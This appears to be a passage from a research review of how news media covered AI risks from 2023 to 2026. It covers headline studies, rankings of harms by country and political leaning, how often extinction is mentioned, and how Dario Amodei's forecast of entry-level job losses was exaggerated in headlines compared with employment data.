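There was soon so much AI news that many researchers read only the headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines from the British press between January and May 2023 and grouped them by themes they identified as they read. "Impending danger" was one of the main themes, along with explanations of the technology and accounts of what it did badly or harmfully. Only a minority of headlines concerned helpful uses.

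Two other studies of headlines give a more positive picture. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) examined headlines from November 2022 to March 2023 and, according to Vicsek and colleagues, found that positive coverage still dominated. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines published from June 2022 to May 2023 in ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, but positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent.

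These results can all be right. The British press may have been gloomier, and headlines that aren't positive can be neutral rather than frightening. Many headlines are also hard to classify. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", from *The New York Times*. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether to class that as a worry or a question about policy.

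An index of "AI anxiety" measures how strongly headlines give the impression that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who make it. It combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI performs the action, whether the verb is one normally used of people, how much the headline refers to the future, and whether it mentions dangers such as machines escaping human control. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by about 11 percent overall. It fell by 7 percent in the five national newspapers studied and rose by 61 percent in the five regional ones.

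The regional newspapers had started from a lower level, and some had published very little about AI before. At Munich's *Münchner Merkur*, the number of AI headlines grew almost 38-fold. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms that suddenly took up the subject lacked the expertise to cover it soberly. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional newspaper that already covered AI, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers, and many of its articles were about local people and projects.

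The index is a rough measure of alarm. "Can ChatGPT plan your holiday?" would probably gain points for its human-sounding verb, its use of "your" and its easy wording, though it describes no threat. A headline that names a person or an organisation scores lower, so an extinction warning from a named scientist would score lower than the same warning from an anonymous one. The nine features are also only loosely related to one another. Their reliability coefficient is 0.587, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.7.

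Headlines are likely to be more frightening than the articles beneath them, because they have to attract clicks and have little room to give a probability or quote a dissenting expert. Coverage of the 2023 extinction statement followed this pattern. Karanouh assumes that readers take the headline for the main point, and those who do may never correct their first impression.

None of these studies measured the size of this gap, though, because none coded the headline and the body of the same articles separately. This also makes it harder to compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch, because most of the earlier studies used whole articles and many of the later ones used headlines. For example, Vicsek and colleagues found cautious articles and Roe and Perkins found worried headlines, but they studied different kinds of text from different countries, so the contrast doesn't show that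 journalists became more alarmed. The studies by Ryazanov's team and by Sanguinetti and Palomo are better evidence of change, because each applied one method to coverage from before and after the launch.

### Drama instead of hype

The researchers João Magalhães and Rik Smit think that asking whether coverage is hyped or alarmist misses how journalists tell the story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their analysis of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found a recurring idea that AI will certainly transform society, but that nobody knows whether the result will be good. They call this idea "open-ended technological inevitability".

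One proposed alternative to the term "hype" is "mediated technological drama". In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part while reporting on the others. All of the three newspapers studied compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Such comparisons raise the stakes but leave the outcome open, so the same article can convey both fascination and dread.

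An article can give equal space to hopes and fears and still assume throughout that AI's spread is unstoppable, which tallies of positive and negative articles miss. In Entman's terms, that assumption removes a remedy, because a reader who takes the spread of AI as given has little reason to consider refusing it. Magalhães argues that journalists thereby "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. That is a political judgement, and someone who thinks AI is unstoppable would call the same coverage accurate. The University of Manchester gives no counts, so it is unclear how much of the coverage fits the pattern.

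The tone of coverage seems to have steadied after the first excitement about ChatGPT. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* analyses 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Early interest in its novelty gave way to more stable coverage of schools, professions and government. Coverage tended towards "cautious optimism", with more positive emotion in South and East Asia and more scepticism in the West. The analysis relied on automatically generated data about the articles, which can reveal broad patterns across many languages but cannot show whether an article gave the evidence for a particular warning.

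### Why the studies disagree

In 2023 Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was largely positive and mostly concerned with business and the economy. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German research centre CAIS (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), likewise calls the overall tenor of reporting "positive-optimistic". The 2023 review could include little research on newspaper coverage after ChatGPT, so it does not contradict the later findings of a darker tone. The other disagreements arise largely because researchers read different material and counted different things.

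| Researchers | What they read | What counted as worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Cools and colleagues | Whole articles in two American newspapers | A dystopian frame, including machines that take jobs |
| Chuan and colleagues | Whole articles in five American newspapers | Any risk, including poor performance |
| Nguyen and Hekman | Whole articles in two newspapers and two technology publications | Negative vocabulary, or one of four immediate harms |
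| Vicsek and colleagues | Whole articles in three American newspapers | Costs that outweigh benefits, including poor performance |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences mentioning AI on 18 free websites | Any of 19 semantic frames |
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines | Themes such as "impending danger" |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Headlines in ten newspapers from five countries | Negative wording, or signs that AI acts independently |

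The choice of newspapers can reverse a study's result. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, benefits dominated 58 percent of the articles in *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half the sample. In the remaining articles, from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, costs dominated 46 percent and benefits only 34 percent, almost the reverse of the published result. Ryazanov's team left out all three newspapers because they charge for access, and instead included tabloids and sites with far larger audiences.

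The coding rules matter at least as much. A calm article might explain how criminals use AI to imitate relatives' voices on the phone, say how many people lost money last year, and advise readers to agree on a family password. Four of the seven teams would count it as worrying despite its measured framing, because it describes a risk, focuses mainly on costs, mentions cybercrime, and would almost certainly contain a danger frame. Several of those teams could miss a light-hearted column that ends by wondering whether robots will kill us all.

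Another common complaint is that coverage is polarised. Morris (2026), in *VET*, writes that American news and social media offer "polarized caricatures" of AI, and sorts them into four narratives: Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. Hype and Doom both present AI as powerful and improving quickly, but differ on whether that is good. Morris argues that headlines about the 2023 extinction statement implied that the end might be near, although some signatories only wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero.

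Morris argues from examples and does not count articles. Many of the examples of Hype are essays by investors and the heads of AI companies, and the examples of Doom include books and interviews. The debate that journalists report on may well be polarised, but an article that quotes both camps need not be. In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 15 percent of articles mentioned only costs and 18 percent only benefits, while 49 percent mentioned both but let one side dominate.

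It doesn't refute Morris, who was describing the media of early 2026. Content analyses also count every article once, however many people read it. If the most extreme articles attract the most readers, the news people read could be polarised even though most articles are moderate.

The studies include little recent news. Among those with known dates, the study that the GDELT Project describes has the latest coverage, ending around November 2024, and those that coded full articles in detail stop well before that. No content analysis yet covers the months after mid-2026, including September, when warnings of extinction made headlines, and 2025 and early 2026 are almost as poorly documented. The finding that catastrophe makes up a small part of AI news therefore comes from a period when AI was much less capable, and it may no longer hold.

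## Which dangers get the most coverage, and does that depend on country and politics?

News outlets write far more about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination than about human extinction. The order of dangers by amount of coverage is fairly similar across countries, though some dangers get a considerably larger share in one country than in another. In the United States, outlets on the left and right sometimes report the same type of danger but disagree about who the victims are.

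Most of the evidence comes from two 2025 studies by the same three researchers. Both cover January 2022 to October 2024 and start from the same archive of online news, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Sorting harms from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched the GDELT archive for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car" and found about 1.2 million articles in English. They kept national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, and dropped those it classed as satire, conspiracy or otherwise questionable. That left 163,314 links, but most led to missing pages or pages that required readers to subscribe or register. The final sample had 42,853 articles from 27 countries, and 43 percent of the articles were American.

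The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, three tasks:

1. Decide whether each article described any effect of AI, good or bad. It picked out 32,439.
2. Summarise every negative effect in one sentence. It wrote 47,731 summaries, from 16,312 articles.
3. Assign each summary to one of 30 types of harm, which the researchers grouped into 12 categories.

To check the third task, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97), but GPT-4o agreed with them much less. Its average F1 score was 0.60 out of 1. F1 combines recall, the share of the summaries belonging in a category that GPT-4o put there, with precision, the share of the summaries it put in a category that belonged there. The researchers kept only the six categories with a recall of at least 0.7.

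| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Jobs and the economy, deception, political misuse, authoritarian governments, defamation, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright and other rights, online crime |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Mental health, over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity and human contact |
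| Content safety | 8.3% | Hate speech, sexual images, harm to children, violent extremism |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy use, water use, mining for hardware |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several harms. The paper's abstract lists content safety before cognitive risks, but cognitive risks are well ahead in its results.

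The researchers' recall rule excluded "system and operational risks", such as security flaws and dangerous malfunctions, which would have ranked near the top. GPT-4o put 6,766 summaries in this category, twice as many as in cognitive risks, but it missed about half of the true cases in the test. Even in the two largest remaining categories, about a third of GPT-4o's labels in the test disagreed with the human coders'. Errors of that size could reorder content safety and existential risks, which are a percentage point apart, but they could not close the gap between 7 percent and 51 percent.

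Risks in the "societal" category need not be societal-scale. A false accusation against one person counts because defamation is on the list, while human extinction belongs to a different category. The largest part of the societal category is economic harm, which appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles, followed by deception and manipulation with 18.5 percent. The 50.6 percent figure therefore does not show that half of the coverage concerned dangers to a whole society.

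### Differences between countries

A second paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), used a similar method to compare six countries. This one sorted harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o extracted 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. It did much better with these domains, averaging an F1 of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted themselves.

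The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each kind of danger.

| Danger | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety and failures | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
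| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human–computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| *Number of articles* | *7,983* | *2,114* | *1,255* | *561* | *266* | *206* |

In five of the six countries, the two most covered dangers were socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and weak regulation, and malicious use, which includes fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks. In Israel, discrimination narrowly came second. Human–computer interaction, mostly people relying too much on AI, came last in every country. The countries differed most on socioeconomic and environmental harm, which 45 percent of the South African articles mentioned but only 25 percent of the Israeli ones.

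Allaham and colleagues conclude that Britain considers malicious use the most important category, but it led by only 25 articles out of 2,114 in the British sample. The smaller samples also depend heavily on single outlets. The *Daily Maverick* published 72 percent of the South African articles and *The Jerusalem Post* 71 percent of the Israeli ones, so some apparent national differences may reflect one newsroom's habits. The researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid may explain why South African outlets wrote so much about discrimination. That is plausible, but with only 206 articles, chance could account for the four-point gap between South Africa and the United States.

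The regional figures from the 27-country study have similar weaknesses. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of European articles and 6.7 percent of North American ones, and was least common in Africa. But most of the European sample was British, the Middle Eastern sample covered only Israel and Turkey, and Latin America was missing. Both studies also left out articles in languages other than English, such as Hindi, Zulu and Hebrew.

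Countries may also differ in how negative their news is in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to infer the lesson of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a lesson about caution, such as risk, harm or the need for regulation. The gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers controlled for how negative each article was.

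That adjustment may remove too much, because warning about AI is likely to make an article negative. A comparison with 4,000 articles on other subjects is more convincing. The models rated about 41 percent of the North American articles on other subjects negative, compared with 33 percent of those on AI. In the other regions, they rated 15 to 25 percent of the articles on other subjects negative, and 13 to 15 percent of those on AI. North American outlets were therefore more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but they were even more negative about other subjects.

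### Left and right in the United States

Allaham's team also grouped the American articles by their outlet's political rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. The table compares outlets rated left with those rated right and omits the three groups in between.

| Danger | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
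| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing ones, but the two sides focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn "the founding fathers as people of color" and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a facial recognition program had matched her to a carjacking suspect. In Entman's terms, the two sides defined the problem differently, and counting only how often each covered discrimination would miss that disagreement.

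Reports of malicious use split in the same way. In right-leaning coverage, the danger was that the government would "make AI woke", while in left-leaning coverage it was that somebody would use AI to "push far-right agenda on social media". GPT-4o summarised the articles and did not extract quotations, so these phrases may not be the journalists' own. Who gets blamed is therefore better evidence of politicisation than the exact wording.

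The two sides also wrote about different failures of AI systems. Left-wing outlets tended to describe systems that were not good enough, such as a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might become too capable and wipe out humanity or take control of it. The worldwide sample had a similar but modest difference, with existential risk mentioned in 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. Environmental harm was more common in left-wing outlets, at 2.4 percent of articles compared with 0.7 percent in right-wing ones. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, but those outlets supplied very few articles, and three out of 13 would give that percentage.

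The "right" group in the American sample is also narrow, with over half of its roughly 460 articles coming from Hot Air, a political blog, and NewsBusters, a site devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media. It is unsurprising that such sites accused AI of favouring liberal news sources. Centre-right outlets, which included *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business, mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 40.2 percent of their articles, more than any other group, so the low figure on the right does not reflect a steady decline in concern from left to right.

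Research on Fox News, a far larger outlet, supports part of the pattern. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that the channel presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as a problem for individuals to handle themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", after the anti-communist scares of the twentieth century, and argues that it limits which kinds of regulation seem legitimate. Hansen writes openly from a political standpoint, and the analysis covers only one broadcaster.

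PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* describes an analysis of 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021, in which liberal outlets used more negative language about AI than conservative ones. This need not contradict the findings above, because the analysis measured the emotional tone of AI coverage in general, whereas Allaham's team looked only at articles that already mentioned a harm. A conservative outlet could write positively about AI most of the time and still accuse it of political bias whenever it was critical. The division is also not universal, as Roe and Perkins found no strong political polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT.

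### Does extinction dominate the news?

Some critics of the press believe that AI catastrophe gets heavy coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says that in 2023 the media were "flooded with doomsday scenarios", and cites a *TIME* cover from that June that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists six headlines, one of them about AI that could "kill all humans" within a decade, and calls future catastrophe "a prominent feature of public representations of AI". Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that such stories exist but cites research in which negative angles do not dominate.

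The article counts support the Reuters Institute. In the 27-country study, 7.2 percent of the articles that mentioned a harm mentioned an existential one, which is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all 42,853. The true figure may be lower, since in the test GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential summaries but also labeled others as existential by mistake. The instructions printed in the paper define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying mistake. Given the high recall, the model probably classified summaries by the category's name rather than this definition.

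The six-country study has no separate figure for extinction because the MIT list has no category for it. The list puts AI systems that turn against people under "AI system safety and failures", along with chatbots that give unreliable answers. That whole domain appeared in about 19 percent of articles.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found 7,787 articles published in *The Wall Street Journal* through the end of 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. These articles rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. Software sorted them into recurring topics. The 14 topics that clearly concerned AI risk matched only four of the MIT domains (privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm), and none matched AI system safety.

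This is only weak support, because such software can overlook a subject that comes up rarely or in passing, and a business newspaper may have little reason to cover extinction. The match with the MIT domains was also loose. Most of the articles behind the peak in "misinformation" coverage were about AI laws and policy.

Extinction can still be prominent in coverage even if few articles mention it. *TIME*'s cover would count as one article at most, as would a technology column that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph. Counting articles equally can also exaggerate the attention that extinction gets, because an article about office software counts as existential if its last line mentions the end of humanity. Neither of Allaham's studies coded headlines separately, so they cannot show whether extinction is more common in headlines than in article text. They also did not weight articles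 by readership.

The 7.2 percent is an average over 34 months. A burst of warnings in a few weeks, like the one in May 2023, could leave a stronger impression than the same number of articles spread evenly. Someone who sees the same warning on five websites may also remember it as many separate warnings.

Television could also differ from the web. Knowledge at Wharton's *Has media bias become more prevalent in cable news* reports that over ten years, American cable channels came to cover increasingly different topics from the broadcast networks, which gave a larger share of their segments to subjects such as technology. A viewer's idea of which AI dangers are in the news may therefore depend on the channel, but nobody has ranked AI dangers on television as these studies did for the web.

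### Should risk assessors use the news?

Allaham's team wants governments, companies and auditors to use news coverage when they assess the risks of AI. Most assessments rely on experts, many of them in rich Western countries or employed by the companies whose products they assess. Journalists are more independent, and they have exposed harms that developers missed or ignored. In the Netherlands they investigated an algorithm behind a scandal over child benefits, and in the United States they found racial bias in COMPAS, software that courts used to predict reoffending. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues failures of AI systems, already takes many of its cases from newspapers.

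The 27-country study gives some support to the idea that the news can fill gaps. The researchers started from a list of risks based on eight government policies and 16 company policies, and had to add 16 types of harm, including environmental damage, over-reliance on AI and harm to journalism. The six-country study also compared the news with the documents behind the MIT database. Misinformation came last of the seven domains in those documents but fifth in the news. Its researchers suggest that a company with users in South Africa might look at South African coverage and test its system more thoroughly for the harms that feature there.

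Coverage reflects how newsworthy a danger is, not how likely or severe it is. Fake nude images of Taylor Swift made headlines because she is famous, while the same abuse of a schoolgirl may never reach a newspaper. Likewise, how rarely the news mentions extinction is not evidence of how probable it is.

Allaham and colleagues accept much of this. They write that journalism has "its own set of normative and other biases", and in the 27-country study they suggest that shared ideas of newsworthiness may explain why outlets around the world cover similar dangers. They reply that news should be a "complementary source" alongside expert judgement, and that assessors should allow for differences between countries and political camps. They also argue that ranking risks involves values, so assessors need to know what matters to the people affected as well as what experts expect.

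News coverage is more useful for finding harms than for ranking them. One careful investigation can alert risk assessors to a new danger, even if few newspapers follow it up. But a ranking depends on which newspapers the researchers could download, and editors' priorities may not match the public's. A survey would show what South Africans fear from AI more directly than 206 articles, most of them from one website.

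## How have forecasts of mass job loss been reported?

The best-known forecast of mass job loss from AI was that it "could" happen in one to five years. Within a day, some headlines had changed "could" to "will" and the time span to "soon". Unlike a forecast of extinction, this forecast of societal-scale disruption can be compared with monthly employment figures.

### What Amodei told Axios

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The article opened with a warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent "in the next one to five years". This was a paraphrase of Amodei, and the word "bloodbath" in the headline was Axios' own. American unemployment was a little over 4 percent, so the forecast meant the rate would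 at least double, and might almost quintuple, at some point between May 2026 and May 2030.

The Axios article gave no probability for the job losses. Amodei imagined a future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year" and a fifth of people have no job. Axios called this "one very possible scenario". In its account of how the losses would happen, AI companies keep improving their models, the government neither regulates them nor warns the public, and most workers ignore the issue. Then, almost overnight, employers stop hiring, leave vacancies unfilled and replace staff with AI agents.

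Part of that sequence depends on nobody reacting, and Amodei was trying to prompt a reaction. "The first step is warn," he said, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their models. If governments act and the jobs survive, it will be hard to tell whether his forecast was wrong or the response to it prevented the losses. Axios told readers that none of the proposed remedies would change the outlook it had described.

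By the definitions used here, the article was partly alarmist and partly measured. It gave a range and a time span, and it contrasted Amodei's fears with the hopes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But it gave no calculation to support the 10–20 percent figure and quoted no economist who disputed it. It listed about 8,000 job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as signs that companies were pulling back, but CrowdStrike was the only one of the three it quoted as citing AI.

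### From "could" to "will"

*Fortune*'s Chris Morris (2025) kept "could" and the five-year limit in a report on the same day, but began by writing that Amodei was warning that readers' fears about AI and jobs "are absolutely correct". The workplace site Allwork.Space then republished the story as *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Swiftly Decimate Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* (2025), though the line under the headline still had "could" and "one to five years". A day later, Shein (2025) wrote in *Anthropic CEO* that AI "Will Soon Take Nearly Half" of such jobs. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) kept the deadline but left out the uncertainty, which appeared in the first sentence.

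One changed word also altered the unemployment figure in a Tom's Hardware article. The headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cause up to 20% unemployment*, gave the forecast correctly, but the text described unemployment increasing *by* 10–20 percent, where Axios had written *to*. If unemployment started at 4 percent, an increase of 10–20 percentage points would take it to 14–24 percent. If the phrase is read literally, as an increase of a tenth to a fifth, the rate would stay below 5 percent, well under the forecast.

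Some of the certainty came from Amodei himself. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quotes him telling Fox News that "entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems", and he told Axios that most people were unaware "that this is about to happen". Neither remark includes a number, so a headline that combines the "will" from one statement with the "half" from another makes a stronger claim than either.

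Later reports of the warning omitted other details. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) left "entry-level" out of the headline, which extended the warning from junior staff to all office workers. The headline also said "Within 5 Years", as did *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) three weeks later. Five years from those headlines would be late 2031, a year and a half after the original deadline. Puri's summary spoke of "some" entry-level jobs instead of half. In September 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) had put a single figure in the headline, although the line below explained that Anthropic had outlined three levels of disruption.

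Careful writers and critics made similar changes to Amodei's forecast. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Stanford economists meant to separate "hype from reality", says Amodei predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20 percent unemployment. It omits the qualifier "entry-level", the time span and the lower unemployment figure. In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the idea that AI will wipe out half of *all* jobs "ridiculous". Amodei's forecast was far narrower, and exaggerating it made it easier to mock as well as more frightening.

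Amodei's own message also changed. In May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and there may be work for as many lawyers as before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported the change along with Amodei's caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could leave too little time for demand to grow. The headline attributed the word "bloodbath" to Amodei, although it was Axios's. A month later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar "bloodbath"*, Amodei was again arguing that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

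### The economists' warning of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. Yoshua Bengio and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate known for doubting large claims about AI and productivity.

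The signatories said that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job displacement as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. Poets&Quants (2026) noted that they prescribed no policies. They also didn't estimate how many jobs would be lost, so reporters had no figure to make more alarming.

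Outlets found different stories in the same four sentences:

- KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story on a Texas television station's website, opened with the possibility that AI "could put many people out of work". It quoted the passage on living standards two paragraphs later.
- Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, made the economists' ignorance the story and said they were "flying blind". He credited the fog remark to Korinek, whereas the Stanford release attributes it to Cunningham.
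- Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’* used the statement's own phrase, which could describe something good or bad.
- China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) printed all three of the statement's points, then added figures from a digital marketing company, including 85–92 million jobs displaced worldwide by 2030.
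- The newsletter Platformer, in a headline reproduced in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), called the statement "the loudest warning about AI and jobs yet".

China Daily's addition was the most misleading of these choices. The newspaper also reported the same marketing company's forecast that AI would create 97–170 million jobs, but a hurried reader could easily attribute both numbers to the Nobel laureates. Platformer's headline presented one example of a risk as the subject of the whole statement. Its article included a useful comparison, a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the month before in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

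### What has happened to jobs so far

Brynjolfsson also led the most discussed study of the American evidence, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees. The study sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026.

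| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | About −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

The study's main figure, a 19 percent shortfall, comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, a fall of 11 percent. There would have been 110 if their numbers had grown like those of other young workers, and 89 is 19 percent below that. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It had been 15 percent in July 2025.

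Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The SIEPR review adds that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates and when AI could do much less. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Education and interest rates do not obviously explain either pattern, so AI probably accounts for some of the gap, and more of it since 2024 than before.

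Studies of the whole workforce find little change. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution looked for a shift in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to beSpacific's summary, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI spread, and exposure to AI was unrelated to employment. SIEPR's figures also show little difference by exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

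The two sets of findings are compatible because people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, and that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

Some of the disagreement may come from how exposure is measured. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, compared five measures. Some record what workers use AI for, while others estimate what it could do in theory. The measures differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The Stanford team says its pattern holds across several measures.

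Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, well below 10 percent. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect AI to make it noticeably higher within a year. This counts against the early end of Amodei's time range, but the late end remains open because the forecast runs until 2030 and AI is improving quickly.

### Which findings made the news

Studies that forecast job losses and studies that detected none both received coverage. Ground News' *AI is not yet replacing workers in the US, Yale study finds* counted 32 articles on the Yale and Brookings research, including one headlined "Has the AI apocalypse arrived? Not yet", which implies that the apocalypse is still coming. Financial Times' *AI is not killing jobs, finds new US study* erred in the other direction by overstating the finding, since there could be losses in parts of the workforce even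 if the study detected no effect on the whole.

Coverage of the Stanford study has often turned a correlation into a cause. The first version, published in August 2025, reported a relative employment decline of 13 percent. The Star covered it under the headline *AI is already cutting jobs* (2025), which presents AI as the cause. The next spring, the Loeb Center, a careers office at Amherst College, gave students a similar message in *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect on young workers’ job* (2026). It cites a "13% employment drop between 2022 and 2026", apparently the same figure without the word "relative" and with a later end date.

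Coverage of the August 2026 revision was a real-life version of the two Ostrel reports. The headlines included Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* and GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Each overstated a different half of the result. Politis asserted a cause in its headline, though its text was more careful, and GPA drew a conclusion about unemployment from payroll records, which count people with jobs but not people looking for them. Both halves could fit in a headline, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had shown in the title of their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which ends with the 19 percent figure.

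Improving figures can also appear under a gloomy headline. Goldman Sachs cut its estimate of the net American jobs lost to AI from about 16,000 a month to 11,000. Even the higher figure amounts to a little over 0.1 percent of American jobs a year. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the lower estimate in the first paragraph of *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, under a headline with the warning that things were "about to get worse".

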